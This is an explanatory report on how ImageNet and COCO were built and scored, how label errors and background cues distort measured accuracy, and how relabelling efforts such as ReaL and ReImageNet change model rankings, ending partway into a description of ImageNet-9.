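# ImageNet and COCO as benchmarks: how label errors, backgrounds and object size affect measured reliability

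## What ImageNet and COCO contain and how models are scored on them

ImageNet and COCO (Common Objects in Context) are large collections of photographs that researchers use to train and test computer vision systems. ImageNet is used mainly for image classification, which means naming what a picture shows, and COCO mainly for object detection, which means finding every object of certain kinds and marking where each one is. Both are benchmarks, with a fixed set of images and a fixed answer key, so anyone can score a model and compare the result with other people's.

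ImageNet and COCO are both more than ten years old and still heavily used. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, call ImageNet accuracy the most widely reported metric in visual recognition and add that most researchers still use the original 2012 labels. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, describe COCO as the de facto benchmark for detection, and the review *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) still treats it as one.

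### The making of ImageNet

The name "ImageNet" refers to both a database and a benchmark, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes. By August 2014, the database held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. Its makers derived the benchmark from it for a yearly competition, held from 2010 to 2017. The benchmark has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. In this report, "ImageNet" means the benchmark, which is often written ImageNet-1k. The organisers kept the test labels hidden, so published scores normally come from the validation images.

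ImageNet's concepts come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that arranges groups of synonyms in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014) picked the 1,000 classes so that none is above another in that hierarchy. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the benchmark has had 120 dog breeds since.

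To find pictures of a class, ImageNet's makers typed its WordNet synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they also used longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at the candidate images alongside a definition of the class and picked the ones that contained such an object. Several workers voted on each image, and the number depended on the class. An image might need five voters for "Burmese cat" but far fewer for "cat". For each class, at least ten people judged an initial sample of images, and the makers used their votes to work out how much agreement the class needed. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the votes reached that level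 of agreement.

The workers said yes or no to a single class, which the search query had already determined, rather than choosing among all 1,000. If a photograph found by searching for "strawberry" also shows an apple, its label is "strawberry" and the apple goes unrecorded. Volkov and colleagues point out that the label therefore often doesn't match the most prominent object in the picture. Images that fit more than one of the 1,000 classes are called multi-label images, but each still has only one label.

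Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. They checked only whether the given label was true, so they could not count missing labels. Later annotators disagree sharply even about how many given labels are wrong, and Volkov and colleagues estimate the share at about 12% in the validation set.

### The making of COCO

In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) objected that this kind of image search favours what they called iconic views. For example, the top web results for "bike" show an unobstructed bike from the side, near the centre of a tidy photograph. They suspected that recognition systems did well on iconic views and badly on everything else. So they collected amateur photographs from Flickr, searching for pairs of objects such as "dog + car", or for an object together with a scene. Workers then removed the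 remaining iconic images.

COCO's 328,000 images show much busier scenes than ImageNet's. The average COCO image contains 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories. Only 10% of COCO images show a single category, compared with over 60% of the images in ImageNet's detection contest, which is a separate task from the classification benchmark.

Annotation went in three stages:

- **Categories.** Eight workers looked at each image and marked one example of every category they saw. One worker's mark was enough for the category to count as present.
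- **Instances.** Eight workers put a cross on each further object of that category, up to ten per worker.
- **Outlines.** One worker traced each object, and three to five others judged the tracing. Only about a third of the workers passed the training task for this stage.

Each object's box is the smallest rectangle that encloses its outline. Lin and colleagues planned 91 categories and released 80. They dropped some because they were too ambiguous to label (street signs, doors) and others because there were too many instances (shoes, hats).

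They also estimated how much the first stage could miss. If each worker has at least an even chance of noticing a category, the chance that all eight overlook it is at most 0.5 to the eighth power, or about 0.4%. This low figure applies only to objects that are easy to notice. If each worker had a one-in-five chance of noticing a cup half hidden behind a laptop, for example, all eight would miss it 17% of the time by the same arithmetic.

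Tracing every object in a dense group, such as bananas on a truck, would be tedious. Once workers had outlined 10 to 15 objects of a category in an image, they painted over the rest as a single region and marked it "crowd". The scoring ignores these regions, so detections there neither raise nor lower a detector's score. Singh and colleagues inspected thousands of outlines in the 2017 version of COCO and found groups that annotators had outlined as one object without marking them "crowd", as well as objects with no outline at all.

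### Scoring a classifier on ImageNet

Most classifiers take a square image of fixed size, so photographs must first be resized and cropped. The usual method, which *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) calls standard single-crop testing, resizes the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels and then keeps the central 224 by 224 square. Recent work such as *Cauchy-Schwarz Regularizers* (2025) still uses it. A 4:3 photograph loses about 43% of its area, which does little harm as long as the object is in the middle, as ImageNet's objects mostly are.

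The model then gives each of the 1,000 classes a score, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of answers that count as correct:

top-1 accuracy = (images whose highest-scoring class equals the label) ÷ (all images)

With 50,000 validation images, one percentage point is 500 photographs.

The same model can have different ImageNet scores depending on its weights and how the images are prepared. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, lists two sets of trained weights for the network ResNet-50. The older set scores 76.13% with images resized to 256 pixels. The newer set scores 80.858% with images resized to 232 pixels and, more importantly, a better training recipe. According to the documentation, there is also no standard way to prepare images for PyTorch's pretrained models. Anyone who reports or checks an ImageNet score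 should therefore specify the weights and preprocessing.

The competition's organisers preferred top-5 accuracy, which lets a system name five classes and counts it right if the label is among them. They chose this because a picture of a strawberry and an apple has two good answers but only one label. Russakovsky and colleagues found that top-1 and top-5 accuracy ranked the entrants in the same order, and from 2012 they used top-5 alone. Top-1 has since become the headline figure, under which naming the unlabelled object counts as an error.

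### Scoring a detector on COCO

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. To decide whether a box is right, the scoring code measures its overlap with a true box of the same class, as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area that both boxes cover) ÷ (area that at least one of them covers)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. An error of a few pixels lowers the IoU more for small objects than for large ones. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a 10-by-10-pixel object inside a predicted box of 20 by 20 pixels. The box is off by about 5 pixels in each direction, which is no worse than an average human annotator, but the IoU is 0.25.

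The scoring code then matches predictions to true boxes, separately for each class and overlap threshold. Going from the most to the least confident prediction, it matches each one to the true box it overlaps most, provided that the overlap reaches the threshold and no earlier prediction has been matched to that box. A matched prediction is a true positive. Any other is a false positive, including a second box on an object that already has a match. Precision is the share of predictions so far that are true positives, and recall is the share of all true objects found so far.

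An invented case shows how these turn into a score. A test set contains four boats, and a detector returns five boxes:

| Prediction, most confident first | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | false positive | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | false positive | 0.60 | 0.75 |

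COCO's procedure, which *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) sets out step by step, uses 101 levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each level, it takes the highest precision in this table at that recall or a higher one. The precision is 1.00 for the 51 levels up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 for the next 25 levels, up to a recall of 0.75, and zero for the last 25, because the detector never found the fourth boat. The mean is 0.69, which is the average precision for boats at one threshold.

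Older benchmarks used a single IoU threshold of 0.50. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains that COCO put more weight on accurate boxes by repeating the calculation at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box from the earlier example, with its IoU of 0.67, counts as correct at only four of the ten. The main score, AP, is the mean over all ten thresholds and all 80 classes. Papers also call it mAP or AP50:95, and they use AP50 for the score at the 0.50 threshold alone, which is higher. The same procedure works for object outlines, with IoU computed from pixels instead of boxes.

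COCO's AP score gives every class the same weight, however common it is. People made up about 30% of the outlined objects in the 2014 training and validation images, but "person" counts for only one eightieth of the score. AP also summarises a detector's performance over all confidence levels, whereas someone who installs a detector in a vehicle has to pick one. For this reason, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that AP is good for comparing algorithms but gives an engineer rather little information about how well a particular configuration performs.

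### Reliability, and two ways a score can mislead

Reliability here means accuracy that holds when the usual cues are absent. A cue is anything in an image that helps a model reach an answer. Cues can come from the foreground, meaning the pixels of the labelled object, such as a boat's hull, or from the context, meaning the scene and other things around the object. A spurious cue is a feature that tends to appear with a label in the dataset but is not part of the labelled object, such as the water around the boat.

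A model can reasonably use context to identify objects. Lin and colleagues built COCO partly because many small or unclear objects are impossible to identify without it. Relying on context becomes a problem when a model labels an image "boat" because of the water and would do so even if there were no boat, or when it fails to recognise a boat on a trailer.

Label errors, which are wrong or missing annotations, can make a benchmark score misstate a model's reliability. In the five-box example, the third box was a false positive. If that box in fact lay on a fifth boat that the annotators had overlooked, completing the annotations would make the first four predictions all correct and raise the average precision from 0.69 to 0.80, although the detector had not changed. Label errors can also raise a model's score, when the model repeats a mistake in the annotations. The remedy in both cases is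 re-annotation, or labelling the same images again with more care.

Even when every label is right, the score can be just as misleading if the test images are too similar to the training images. ImageNet's makers gathered the validation images with the same kinds of query as the training images. COCO's makers split one pool of photographs into parts. They removed near-duplicates and kept each photographer's pictures together, which keeps the same photograph from appearing in more than one part, but boats still usually appear on water in all of them. Fixing this requires different or altered images rather than better labels.

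Suppose that a test set consists of boats and other vehicles, and that 90% of the images show the vehicle against its usual background. Model A leans heavily on the background and model B hardly does. The numbers are invented:

| Images | Share of test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Unusual background | 10% | 55% | 88% |
| All images | 100% | 91.0% | 89.8% |

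Model A's total is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91.0, and model B's is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 88 = 89.8. A ranks first, even though its score drops 40 points when the background changes, compared with 2 for B. Even with every image labeled correctly, the ranking depends on the mix of images. A leads only while usual backgrounds make up more than about 87% of the test set. With an even split, A would score 75% and B 89%.

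## Checking ImageNet's labels

The boat example assumed that every label was right. Many of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, and the people who have tried to correct them often disagree with one another. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared the earlier relabelling efforts and found that 57.2% of the validation images appeared in more than one of them. Those efforts gave identical labels for only 33% of the validation set, so they disagreed on about four in ten of the shared images. A model's score therefore depends on whose labels one uses and how those people looked for errors.

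### Five kinds of fault

Some labels name the wrong class. One photograph of a suspension bridge is labeled "pier", an obvious mistake, but wrong animal labels are harder to spot. Kisel and colleagues asked a wildlife expert to relabel the 50 validation images in each of four weasel-family classes. The original label was right for 68% of the "mink" images, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% (a single image) of "black-footed ferret".

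Other images have several valid classes. A picture labelled "mouse" (the computer kind) shows a whole desk, with objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor and a printer. Nearly every photograph of a "sports car" also contains a "car wheel", which is another class. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, each with a different label there. They had reviewed labels for 331 of the training copies, and in 219 cases the training label was valid too. A classifier that had memorised one of those 219 photographs with its training label would still be marked wrong on the validation copy.

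Some classes overlap or mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook". When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source vision-language model, on the training images labelled "laptop", it classified 35.8% as laptops and 44.6% as notebooks. In WordNet, a "sunglass" is a convex lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's "sunglass" images show sunglasses, which have their own class. Elephants are split by species into two classes, but may also count as a "tusker". Kisel and colleagues list 151 classes that overlap, mean nearly the same or mostly occur together. OpenCLIP scores 73.5% on these and 86.6% on the rest. In *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick reviewed the 269 wild-animal classes with ecologists and found that 11.9% overlapped with another class and 11.5% had no clear definition.

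Other images show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. For example, 80% of the 50 images labeled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets, which have no ImageNet class. No class is correct for these images, but the original scoring counts "black-footed ferret" as correct.

Finally, a class's training and validation images can show different kinds of object. The training images for "canoe" show mostly canoes, while the validation images show only kayaks. OpenCLIP, which receives each class only as a name, classified 48% of these validation images correctly when the class was called "canoe" and all of them when it was called "kayak". Renaming the class would not help a supervised classifier, because it learned the class from the training images. A related problem affects "planetarium", where 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, so the score for that class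 mostly measures how well a model recognises that building.

### Relabelling what models propose

ImageNet's original workers judged one class at a time, so they could accept "quill" for a picture of a feather boa without seeing the better option. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) used models to suggest classes and had people compare up to eight suggestions side by side. The resulting labels are called Reassessed Labels, or ReaL.

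The suggested labels for each image were the original label, the top predictions of 19 models and any other classes that a model scored highly. This gave 13 suggestions per image, which was too many to check. To shorten the list, five computer vision experts labelled 256 images, and Beyer and colleagues looked for a smaller group of models that still produced at least 97% of the labels the experts had accepted. Six models were enough, which reduced the list to 7.4 suggestions per image.

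When all the models agreed with an image's original label, Beyer and colleagues kept it without consulting raters, which left 24,889 images to check. Five raters answered yes, no or maybe to each suggested label. A statistical method then estimated each rater's error rate and combined the answers accordingly. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater's answer, because ordinary raters are unsure about species. This process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. ReaL leaves out the other 3,163 images because they received no label.

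ReaL accuracy counts a model's top answer as correct if it matches any of the image's labels. ResNet-50 scores 82.94% on this measure, up from 76.10% on the original labels. The original labels, scored as if they were a model's answers, get 90.02%, and two of the models already did slightly better than that in 2020. Gains on the original labels had also begun to come with smaller gains in ReaL accuracy. One extra point of original accuracy went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

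The shortcut that halved the work left a wrong label in place whenever all the models repeated it, because nobody looked at the image.

### Finding likely errors from a model's confidence

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, narrowed the search further with a method called confident learning. It picks out images whose label a trained model considers improbable, in four steps:

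1. A trained model, here ResNet-50, gives every image a probability for each class.
2. From these probabilities, the method estimates a table Q. Its entry for classes i and j is the share of images that have the label i and truly belong to class j.
3. The diagonal of the table holds the correct labels, so the estimated share of errors is ρ = 1 − (sum of the diagonal entries).
4. Each image gets a margin, which is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other class. The method flags the images with the lowest margins, up to the share ρ.

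Suppose an image is labeled "pier", and the model gives "pier" a probability of 0.02 and "suspension bridge" 0.90. The margin is −0.88, so the image would be near the top of the list.

For ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each one, choosing the given label, the model's preferred label, both or neither. If fewer than three of them chose the given label, the image counted as an error. There were 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. A majority chose the model's label for 1,428 of these images, both labels for 597 and neither for 293, while the other 598 had no majority. The 597 images with both classes are errors only in the sense that their label is incomplete.

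Northcutt and colleagues also had experts check a sample of about 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images, with 67 seconds per image instead of the workers' 5. The experts found faults in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since unflagged images make up 89% of the set, the method had missed faults in about 14% of all images, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate from 6% to nearly 20%. About half of this higher figure, which is often quoted as ImageNet's error rate, consists of images that show both classes. Without those images, the experts' percentages imply that roughly 9% of the original labels are wrong.

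Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it nearly reversed their order on the 1,428 images with a clear new label. NASNet-large fell from 1st place to 29th, and the small network ResNet-18 rose from last place to 1st. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes more thoroughly. That may be true, but the comparison favors ResNet-50. These images were selected because ResNet-50's predictions differed from their original labels, and the corrected labels match its predictions. ResNet-50 would therefore do well on them whatever its merits (it came 2nd), and ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same design, probably gives many of the same answers.

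### Expert review of the remaining mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues examined only the images that ViT-3B, a large and very accurate model, got wrong. They tested it on 20,000 validation images with multi-label annotations, which Shankar and colleagues had collected in 2020 by having three experts review the answers of 70 models. ViT-3B scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes.

A panel of five reviewers examined the mistakes and discussed the cases they disagreed on. Some cases required research. In one photograph, ViT-3B classified a yellow car with no taxi sign as a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate.

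The panel decided that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model was right, the image was unclear, or the original label was faulty. In 64% of the remaining 378, the model confused two similar classes. In another 14%, the picture showed something outside ImageNet's classes that resembled one of them, such as a chinchilla that the model classified as a hamster. About 14% came from spurious correlations, as when the model answered "desktop computer" for a desk with no computer on it, and the last 8% involved unusual examples of a class. The panel rated 41% of the 378 as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find the answer obviously wrong.

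Vasudevan and colleagues built a test, ImageNet-M, from 68 of the major mistakes, choosing images that at least three of four strong models had misclassified. The best of the other models they tried got 42 right.

A review like this has to be repeated for each new model. When the panel turned to a second model, Greedy Soups, 198 of the model's answers had never been reviewed, and 46.5% of those proved correct or had a faulty label. Reviewing only the mistakes can also hardly lower a model's score because, as Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge, the panel never sees images where the model's answer matches a wrong label.

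### Re-annotating the whole validation set

People have to look at every image to find errors that models and labels share. Volkov and colleagues did this for all 50,000 validation images and called the result ReImageNet. The researchers trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, who then labelled the images. None was a wildlife specialist, although the project's web page, *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K* (Visual Recognition Group, CTU Prague), lists a wildlife expert alongside them.

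The annotators worked through 97 groups of related classes, typically about seven classes at a time. Before labelling anything, they studied the images of each class, wrote a working definition and changed the name if it did not fit. They then drew a box around each object and gave it every class that applied (a woollen cardigan is both "cardigan" and "wool"). For each image, they could see up to five boxes suggested by the detector OWLv2, as well as OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes with example pictures. They looked up species on iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified wildlife photographs. The researchers also gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to compare the results.

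At first the annotators tried to label every visible object, including socks a few dozen pixels across. This made the labels depend on how hard each person looked, so Volkov and colleagues limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. They also added tags for toys and drawings, reflections, crowds, and objects identifiable only by reading text. A second pass, with suggestions from multimodal language models, was still under way when they published, but they expected only minor changes.

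ReImageNet divides the validation images as follows:

| Original label | One valid class | Several valid classes | No valid class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28,685 | 15,279 | – | 43,964 |
| Wrong | 2,763 | 1,387 | 1,886 | 6,036 |
| Total | 31,448 | 16,666 | 1,886 | 50,000 |

The 6,036 wrong labels make up the 12% that Volkov and colleagues report. Northcutt and colleagues' estimate is close to this, at 9%, when incomplete labels are excluded. Only 57% of the validation images have a single valid class and the correct label, though ordinary top-1 scoring assumes that all of them do.

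### Why the multi-label rates differ

Volkov and colleagues found several valid classes in 33.3% of images and list much lower rates for four earlier efforts. One of these is by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), who took ten validation images per class and asked annotators to choose a label for each distinct object from a short list of candidates. The counts behind the rates show that they are shares of different things:

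| Labels | Images in the count | Multi-label images | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 597 | 11.0% |
| ReaL | 50,000 | 7,443 | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 3,657 | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 2,156 | 21.6% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 16,666 | 33.3% |

The 11.0% is a share of the flagged images, not of ImageNet. Northcutt and colleagues' workers saw only two classes per image, so an image counted toward this figure only if it showed both. ReaL's 14.9% is a share of the whole validation set, but about half of those images kept a single label because no rater saw them. Among the 24,889 images that raters saw, the rate is about 30%.

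The remaining differences in multi-label rates come mostly from the labelling rules. Shankar and colleagues' experts reviewed classes that some model had predicted, and models usually predict a prominent object. ReImageNet's annotators began by labelling everything they could find, which Volkov and colleagues give as the reason for their high rate. ReImageNet also adds broader classes automatically, so every image labelled "agaric" is also labelled "mushroom". Another of its rules lowers the rate by allowing an image of a laptop to be labelled "laptop" or "notebook" but not both, whereas ReaL can record both and so count the image as multi-label. There is no single correct multi-label rate, so any quoted rate should be accompanied by the images and rules used.

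### How the new labels change scores and rankings

Volkov and colleagues score a model with this formula:

accuracy = (1 / |I ∖ N|) × Σ [pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ*]

I is the set of test images, and N is the subset excluded because they have no valid class. For each remaining image i, the bracket is 1 if the model's answer pᵢ is among the accepted classes Lᵢ*, and 0 otherwise. The accepted classes are the annotators' labels plus any listed equivalents, so "notebook" is correct whenever "laptop" is.

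The next table gives scores for five models. EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 are supervised classifiers, SigLIP2 and its larger version SigLIP2-g are vision-language models, and GPT-5.4 is a multimodal language model. All figures are percentages, and the first two rows cover the same 48,114 images.

| Images | EfficientNetV2 | SigLIP2-g | SigLIP2 | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, original labels | 87.07 | 86.74 | 85.82 | 72.54 | 91.33 |
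| All, new labels | 88.23 | 88.99 | 88.43 | 77.64 | 91.38 |
| One valid class, original label right | 93.79 | 94.23 | 93.55 | 80.92 | 96.91 |
| Several valid classes, original label right | 92.49 | 92.42 | 91.75 | 80.59 | 96.68 |
| One valid class, original label wrong | 36.74 | 42.60 | 42.96 | 46.11 | 35.58 |
| Several valid classes, original label wrong | 28.70 | 35.26 | 36.63 | 40.16 | 29.78 |

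EfficientNetV2 scores higher than both SigLIP2 models on the original labels but lower than both on the new ones. Its 0.33-point lead over SigLIP2-g on the original labels comes entirely from images with several valid classes or a wrong label. On the 28,685 images where nothing is wrong with the original label, SigLIP2-g scores higher.

SigLIP2 overtakes EfficientNetV2 for a different reason. EfficientNetV2 is slightly ahead where the original label is right, by about 180 images, but falls about 280 behind where the label is wrong, leaving it roughly 100 behind overall. That margin is small. If exactly one of the two models were right on, say, 4,000 images, chance alone would shift the difference by about 63 images (the square root of 4,000). The order of the two models is therefore much less certain than the finding that the original labels overstated EfficientNetV2's accuracy relative to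 SigLIP2's.

GPT-5.4 gains 5.10 points from the new labels, while EVA-02 gains 0.05. The other two multimodal language models gain 5.4 and 6.1 points, and the vision-language models gain between 2.3 and 3.0. On images with a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 is the best of the five, although it is 14 points behind EVA-02 overall.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found the same pattern in an earlier re-annotation of 625 classes, most of them outside the difficult wildlife groups. EfficientNetV2 again fell behind both SigLIP2 models. GPT-4o gained 6.0 points, and its gap to EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. However, their scoring formula counted every answer as correct on the 1,345 images with no valid class (4.3% of the set), which automatically narrows the differences between models. ReImageNet leaves such images out, and there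 the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 shrinks by about a quarter, from 18.8 points to 13.7.

For a multimodal language model, the way of asking can matter as much as the labels. Kisel and colleagues (2026) compared three ways:

- The model names the object freely, and software matches its answer to the class name with the closest meaning.
- The model chooses from a list of all 1,000 classes.
- The model chooses from four options.

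On the original labels, GPT-4o scored 70.9% with free answers and 76.4% when it was given the full list of classes and software matched any answer not on the list to the nearest class. Earlier researchers had counted such answers as wrong, which substantially lowers some models' scores, since 27% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers were not on the list. Four-option questions inflate scores, and replacing random wrong options with easily confused classes lowers them by 10 to 15 points. Volkov and colleagues used free answers for every multimodal language model, so GPT-5.4's 77.64% might well have been different with a list.

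### Have supervised classifiers learned the old labels' habits?

Supervised classifiers train on labels that came from the same process as the validation labels, so they could learn which of several objects in an image ImageNet's makers tended to name, or which mistakes the makers tended to make.

Beyer and colleagues tested the first possibility with an imaginary model that picks at random from the valid classes for each image. If the original labels were an arbitrary choice among the valid classes, no real model could match them more often than this one. On images labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the imaginary model would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the two best models in the study, matched it 71.1% of the time. The best models did better than the imaginary model on most of the 253 ambiguous classes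 examined.

They concluded that models had learned the quirks of the labelling. But a model that always names the most prominent object would also beat random choice if the original labels favoured prominent objects, so some of the result may not come from learning those quirks. This explanation works less well for "muzzle", because the dog is usually larger than the muzzle it wears. Noisy Student matched the "muzzle" label every time, compared with 73.8% for random choice.

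ReImageNet's figures allow a more direct test, because they include images whose original label is wrong. EVA-02 matches the original label on 90.73% of all 50,000 images, or about 45,365. It matches on 91.33% of the 48,114 images with a valid class, or about 43,943. The other 1,422 matches must be among the 1,886 images with no valid class, so EVA-02 gave the original, wrong label on 75% of them. The same subtraction for GPT-5.4 gives about 760 images, or 40%.

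Some agreement is expected, since a domestic ferret looks like a black-footed ferret and the model has to output some class. EVA-02 is also the stronger classifier, and may be better at finding the nearest class. Still, 75% is a lot of agreement with labels that the annotators rejected, and the old scoring counted every one of these answers as correct.

EVA-02 also repeats wrong labels on images that have a valid class. The table of scores implies that it is right on about 42,570 images whose original label is right. It matches the original label on 43,943 images, so at least 1,370 of those matches must be to wrong labels. These can only come from the 4,150 images that have a valid class but the wrong label. EVA-02 repeats the error on at least 33% of those images and gives a valid answer on 34%.

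Volkov and colleagues also scored some of the models with the earlier sets of labels. The second column below shows the share of original labels that the annotators rejected, counting only images with at least one accepted class.

| Labels | Original label rejected | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 2.3% | 78.20% | 96.34% |
| ReImageNet | 8.6% | 77.64% | 91.38% |
| ReaL | 9.7% | 77.53% | 91.39% |
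| Tsipras and colleagues | 15.3% | 73.85% | 84.70% |

EVA-02 scores lower the more often annotators overrule the original labels, and its scores span almost 12 points, while GPT-5.4's span about 4. This pattern would appear if EVA-02 had learned to reproduce the original labels, but also if some of the annotators had overruled correct ones. On the images that Tsipras and colleagues relabelled, EVA-02 scores 91.0% against ReImageNet's labels, so at least one of the two teams made many mistakes. There is good evidence that supervised classifiers reproduce some of ImageNet's errors, but it does not show how much of their lead depends on doing so.

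### Objections to the new labels

Multi-label scoring is lenient. In one photograph labelled "mouse", ReImageNet also accepts "sweatshirt", "desk" and "window shade", so a model that answered "window shade" would get full marks. If this inflated scores much, models should do better on images with more accepted classes, and they do not. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on images with one valid class, 90.7% with two and 92.3% with six or more. Busier images are harder, though, which could hide some of the benefit. A better check is to use only the 31,448 images with exactly one valid class. On these, EfficientNetV2 scores 88.78%, SigLIP2 89.11% and SigLIP2-g 89.69%, so the new ranking does not depend on lenient scoring. Volkov and colleagues also restore strict scoring by cutting images into crops with one labelled object each.

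A more serious worry is that the annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP. It works on the same principle as SigLIP2, so its suggestions may have nudged the annotators towards labels that SigLIP2 would predict. Kisel and colleagues (2026) showed annotators images on which GPT-4o's labels differed from the new ones, without saying where any of the labels came from. In about half of the disputed single-label cases, the annotators replaced their label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it. They may have done so because GPT-4o's labels were right, because seeing those labels swayed them, or some of each.

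ReaL provides a partial check on whether OpenCLIP's suggestions affected the results. ReaL's own suggestions came from models of 2020 or earlier, none of which matched images to text, and its raters had no connection with the Prague team. As the last table shows, GPT-5.4's scores on ReaL and ReImageNet are within about 0.1 points of each other, as are EVA-02's. OpenCLIP's suggestions therefore did not cause GPT-5.4's large gain. Volkov and colleagues do not report ReaL scores for EfficientNetV2 or the SigLIP2 models, so this check does not cover the change in those models' order.

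The team was also small and European, with members from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. Volkov and colleagues accept that they may have misjudged unfamiliar objects such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. A mistake in a shared definition also affects every image of the class. However, seven people who study a class for as long as they need are likely to be more consistent than thousands of strangers who spend a few seconds on each picture. The definitions and labels are public, and anyone can propose corrections. The labels remain weakest for fine-grained animal classes, since even the wildlife expert could not identify 30% of the "mink" images with certainty.

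### Relabelling the training set

ReImageNet covers only the validation images. The 1.28 million training images have similar faults, but there are far more of them to check by hand, so researchers have mostly used models instead. In *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), Yun, Oh and colleagues used a strong classifier, trained on a large extra image collection, to replace each training image's single label with labels for every region of the image. Models trained on the new labels did better on ImageNet and on other tasks, though Vasudevan and colleagues describe the gains on ImageNet as small.

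Beyer and colleagues removed doubtful images instead of relabelling them. They split the training set into ten parts, trained a model called BiT-L on nine of them and had it classify the tenth, and repeated this until every part had had its turn. They then dropped every image whose label differed from BiT-L's answer, which was about 10% of the total. In a separate change, they trained with a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) that lets a model give high scores to several classes at once. ResNet-50 then reached these ReaL accuracies, where an epoch is one pass through the training images:

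| Training method | 90 epochs | 900 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Cleaned training set | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| Cleaned set and new loss function | 83.1% | 84.1% |

The cleaning makes little difference after 90 epochs of training. After 900, the model trained on the original labels gets worse, probably because longer training lets it memorise the wrong ones, while the model trained on the cleaned set improves.

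This kind of cleaning removes labels that conflict with the rest of the training set, so it misses mistakes that are consistent throughout it. If most training images labelled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets, as the validation images do, BiT-L will learn to give domestic ferrets that label and will keep those images. Cleaning the training set can also lower a validation score, because a model trained only on true canoes would be less likely to answer "canoe" for the kayaks mislabelled as canoes in the validation set.

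## Measuring how far a classifier relies on the background

With corrected labels, researchers can tell whether an answer is right, but not which part of the picture led to it. A classifier that answers "boat" may have recognised the hull, or only the water around it. To find out which, researchers edit the photographs, changing the background or removing either the object or the background, and measure how much accuracy falls.

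### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test called ImageNet-9, which researchers were still using in 2026. They made it in four steps:

1. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish.
2. They kept only images with exactly one bounding box. This gave 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class, or 4,050 test images in all.
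3. They cut out each object with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. In the test set, they also removed bad cut-outs by hand.
4. They put objects and backgrounds together in different ways, which produced seven altered versions of the original images.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
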